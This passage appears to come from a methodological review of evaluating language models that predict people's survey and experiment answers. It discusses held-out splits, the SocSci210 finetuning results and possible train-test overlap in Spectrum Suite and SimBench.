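A split further down the table isn't automatically stricter. A new wave can repeat old questions, as ten of the 22 questions in Bafna and colleagues' survey did, and a new question can go to people who are already in the training data. To claim that a model can predict new people's answers to new questions, a researcher has to hold out both the people and the questions at once. Testing at two levels shows how far an improvement carries over. Suh and colleagues did this with survey organizations, and Liu and colleagues did it with covered and uncovered questions.

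Hate-speech datasets involve two groups of people, those who wrote the posts and those who labeled them. Suppose a dataset has 300 hateful posts, and one author who always adds the same hashtag wrote 200 of them. With a random split, about two thirds of the hateful test posts come from that author, and a classifier that has learned only the hashtag catches all of those. If the researcher puts all of that author's posts in the training data, the same classifier catches none of the hateful test posts. The researcher also has to decide how to split the annotators, and the same annotators can appear in both the training and test data only if the aim is to predict their own further labels.

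### New conditions and new studies

SocSci210 lets researchers compare several of these levels in one dataset. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the dataset, which contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 US experiments. In a typical experiment, participants read one of several texts, called conditions, and then answer questions, called outcomes. The models receive a participant's demographic details, the text that person read and the question, and predict the answer.

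In the headline results, training brought Llama 3 8B's answers 71% closer to people's on new conditions in familiar studies, but brought Qwen2.5 14B's only 26% closer on entirely new studies. Llama learned to write out reasoning before each answer, while Qwen learned to give only the answer. The table uses Llama for every comparison and gives Wasserstein distances on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Held out | Before training | After SFT | After SFT with reasoning | Equal probability for every answer |
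|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 0.219 | 0.077 (65% lower) | 0.063 (71% lower) | 0.180 |
| Outcomes | 0.224 | 0.125 (44% lower) | 0.114 (49% lower) | 0.165 |
| Whole studies | 0.219 | 0.153 (30% lower) | 0.165 (25% lower) | 0.203 |

With the same model and ordinary SFT, the improvement still fell from 65% on new conditions to 30% on new studies, so the large difference between familiar and new studies isn't just a result of comparing two models. Adding the reasoning that GPT-4o-mini wrote for the training examples improved performance in familiar studies and slightly hurt it in new ones.

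The order of the other two levels is less certain. The untrained model did worse than assigning equal probabilities in every test, so part of each improvement came from correcting a poor start. Compared with equal probabilities, SFT lowered the distance by 57% on new conditions, 24% on new outcomes and 25% on new studies. By that standard, new outcomes in a familiar study were no easier than new studies, although the test sets differ and may not be equally hard.

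New conditions may be easy because different texts often change people's answers only slightly. Suppose participants answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and their averages are 3.9 and 4.1 in the two conditions used for training and 4.2 in the held-out one. A model that predicts the training average of 4.0 regardless of the new text is off by 0.2 points. If the predicted and actual distributions have the same shape, that is a distance of 0.033 on the 0-to-1 scale, less than half the distance that SFT achieved. The model would score very well without predicting any of the new text's effect, which is usually what the experimenter wants to know. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that models may have learned how conditions influence answers. To test this, they would need to compare the models with one that copies the answers from the other conditions.

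The same people may also appear in both the training and test data, because the team split the data by condition or outcome, not by person. In some experiments, participants answered under several conditions, and many answered several outcome questions. With the same people in both sets, the model can learn the peculiarities of that sample. This might help explain why the best model's distance on new conditions was 0.063, lower than the 0.090 that the team got by resampling the human answers, which was meant to be the practical limit.

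In a separate test, the team trained models on some of the participants in 170 studies and tested them on others. Training with DPO on 10% of participants, roughly 200 people in a typical study, raised accuracy from 71% to 75%, and adding more participants helped little. A researcher with a small pilot study could use this method to predict the rest of the sample, but it would not help with a study that has no participants yet.

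Even the 40 wholly new studies came from the same US program as the training studies, and all of its samples represent the US population. The results are good evidence about further US experiments of this kind, but not about other countries.

### How separate are Spectrum Suite's splits?

Sorensen and colleagues held out whole data sources, which is stricter than holding out questions or respondents, but some of their training and test sources have common origins. OpinionQA, in the training split, comes from Pew's US surveys. GlobalOpinionQA, in the test split, combines questions from Pew's international surveys with others from the World Values Survey, so part of that test comes from a survey organization already represented in the training data.

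Training and testing on surveys from the same organization, Pew, probably helps a model less than training and testing on the same mathematics problem would. OpinionQA contains Americans' answers, while GlobalOpinionQA asks about many countries. In one printed example, 83% of Uruguayans say terrorism is never justifiable, and seeing how Americans answer that question would help only as far as the two countries agree. OpinionQA is also only a small part of the training. A model could more easily pick up Pew's style, such as its usual answer options.

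GlobalOpinionQA and the World Values Survey are linked, but both are in the test split, so the link doesn't leak test data into training. It does mean that the two results aren't independent. The printed examples from both include questions about membership in voluntary organizations and confidence in institutions. Doing well on both is therefore less convincing than doing well on two unrelated surveys.

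Several tests also resemble training tasks from other sources. If that resemblance inflated the results, accuracy should rise most on the tests that most closely match a training task. The table shows the change in accuracy from the pretrained to the Spectrum-tuned model, in percentage points.

| Test | Closest training data | Gemma | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | OpinionQA | +0.5 | +3.2 | +0.1 |
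| Habermas opinions | OpinionQA and Polis votes | −0.6 | +3.2 | +0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | PRISM and Community Alignment | +0.6 | −0.6 | +2.9 |
| Number Game | None close | +5.9 | +0.8 | +6.6 |
| Flight preferences | None close | −1.4 | 0.0 | −8.6 |

The largest gains and the largest loss were both on tests with no close match in the training data. Film ratings also give no sign that overlap improved results. The training split includes Netflix ratings, and one of the alignment tests is about whether critics' reviews of a film on Rotten Tomatoes are good or bad. Some films may well appear in both, but Spectrum Tuning did not change divergence on that test for any of the three models.

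Memorization during pretraining is also unlikely to explain the gains over pretrained models. One alignment test uses a 120-item personality inventory that the models may have seen in pretraining. After Spectrum Tuning, divergence on this test fell from 0.126 to 0.083 for Gemma and from 0.087 to 0.063 for Llama, but rose slightly for Qwen. The pretrained and Spectrum-tuned versions of each model were pretrained on the same text, so memorized items should help both. Spectrum Tuning could still have helped a model use what it had memorized.

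A search for shared questions would give a firmer answer. The team drew its splits from separate sources but doesn't describe searching them for matching text. Comparing OpinionQA's roughly 1,500 questions with the 1,000 GlobalOpinionQA test cases would take little computation, at most about 1.5 million comparisons. The team could then recalculate divergence without the matching questions. If Gemma's 18% improvement on GlobalOpinionQA stayed about the same, shared questions would not be the cause.

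A smaller concern is that Sorensen and colleagues came to favor a batch size of 512 after seeing the test results, although their main results keep the original size. The three smaller batch sizes they tried gave average divergences of 0.065, 0.063 and 0.063, compared with 0.069 at the original size, so the choice among the three made almost no difference. It would still be best to confirm the improvement on a fresh test set.

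Anyone who uses SimBench as that test set should leave out four of its datasets, which is easy because the benchmark keeps its sources separate. Two of them, OpinionQA and DICES (a set of safety ratings), are in Spectrum Suite's training split. Together they supply 1,000 of the 7,167 whole-population cases (14%), and OpinionQA supplies 984 of the 6,343 group cases (16%). For those cases, a Spectrum-tuned model may have trained on some of the individual answers that make up the correct shares. The team has already tested its models on the other two, GlobalOpinionQA and the Number Game.
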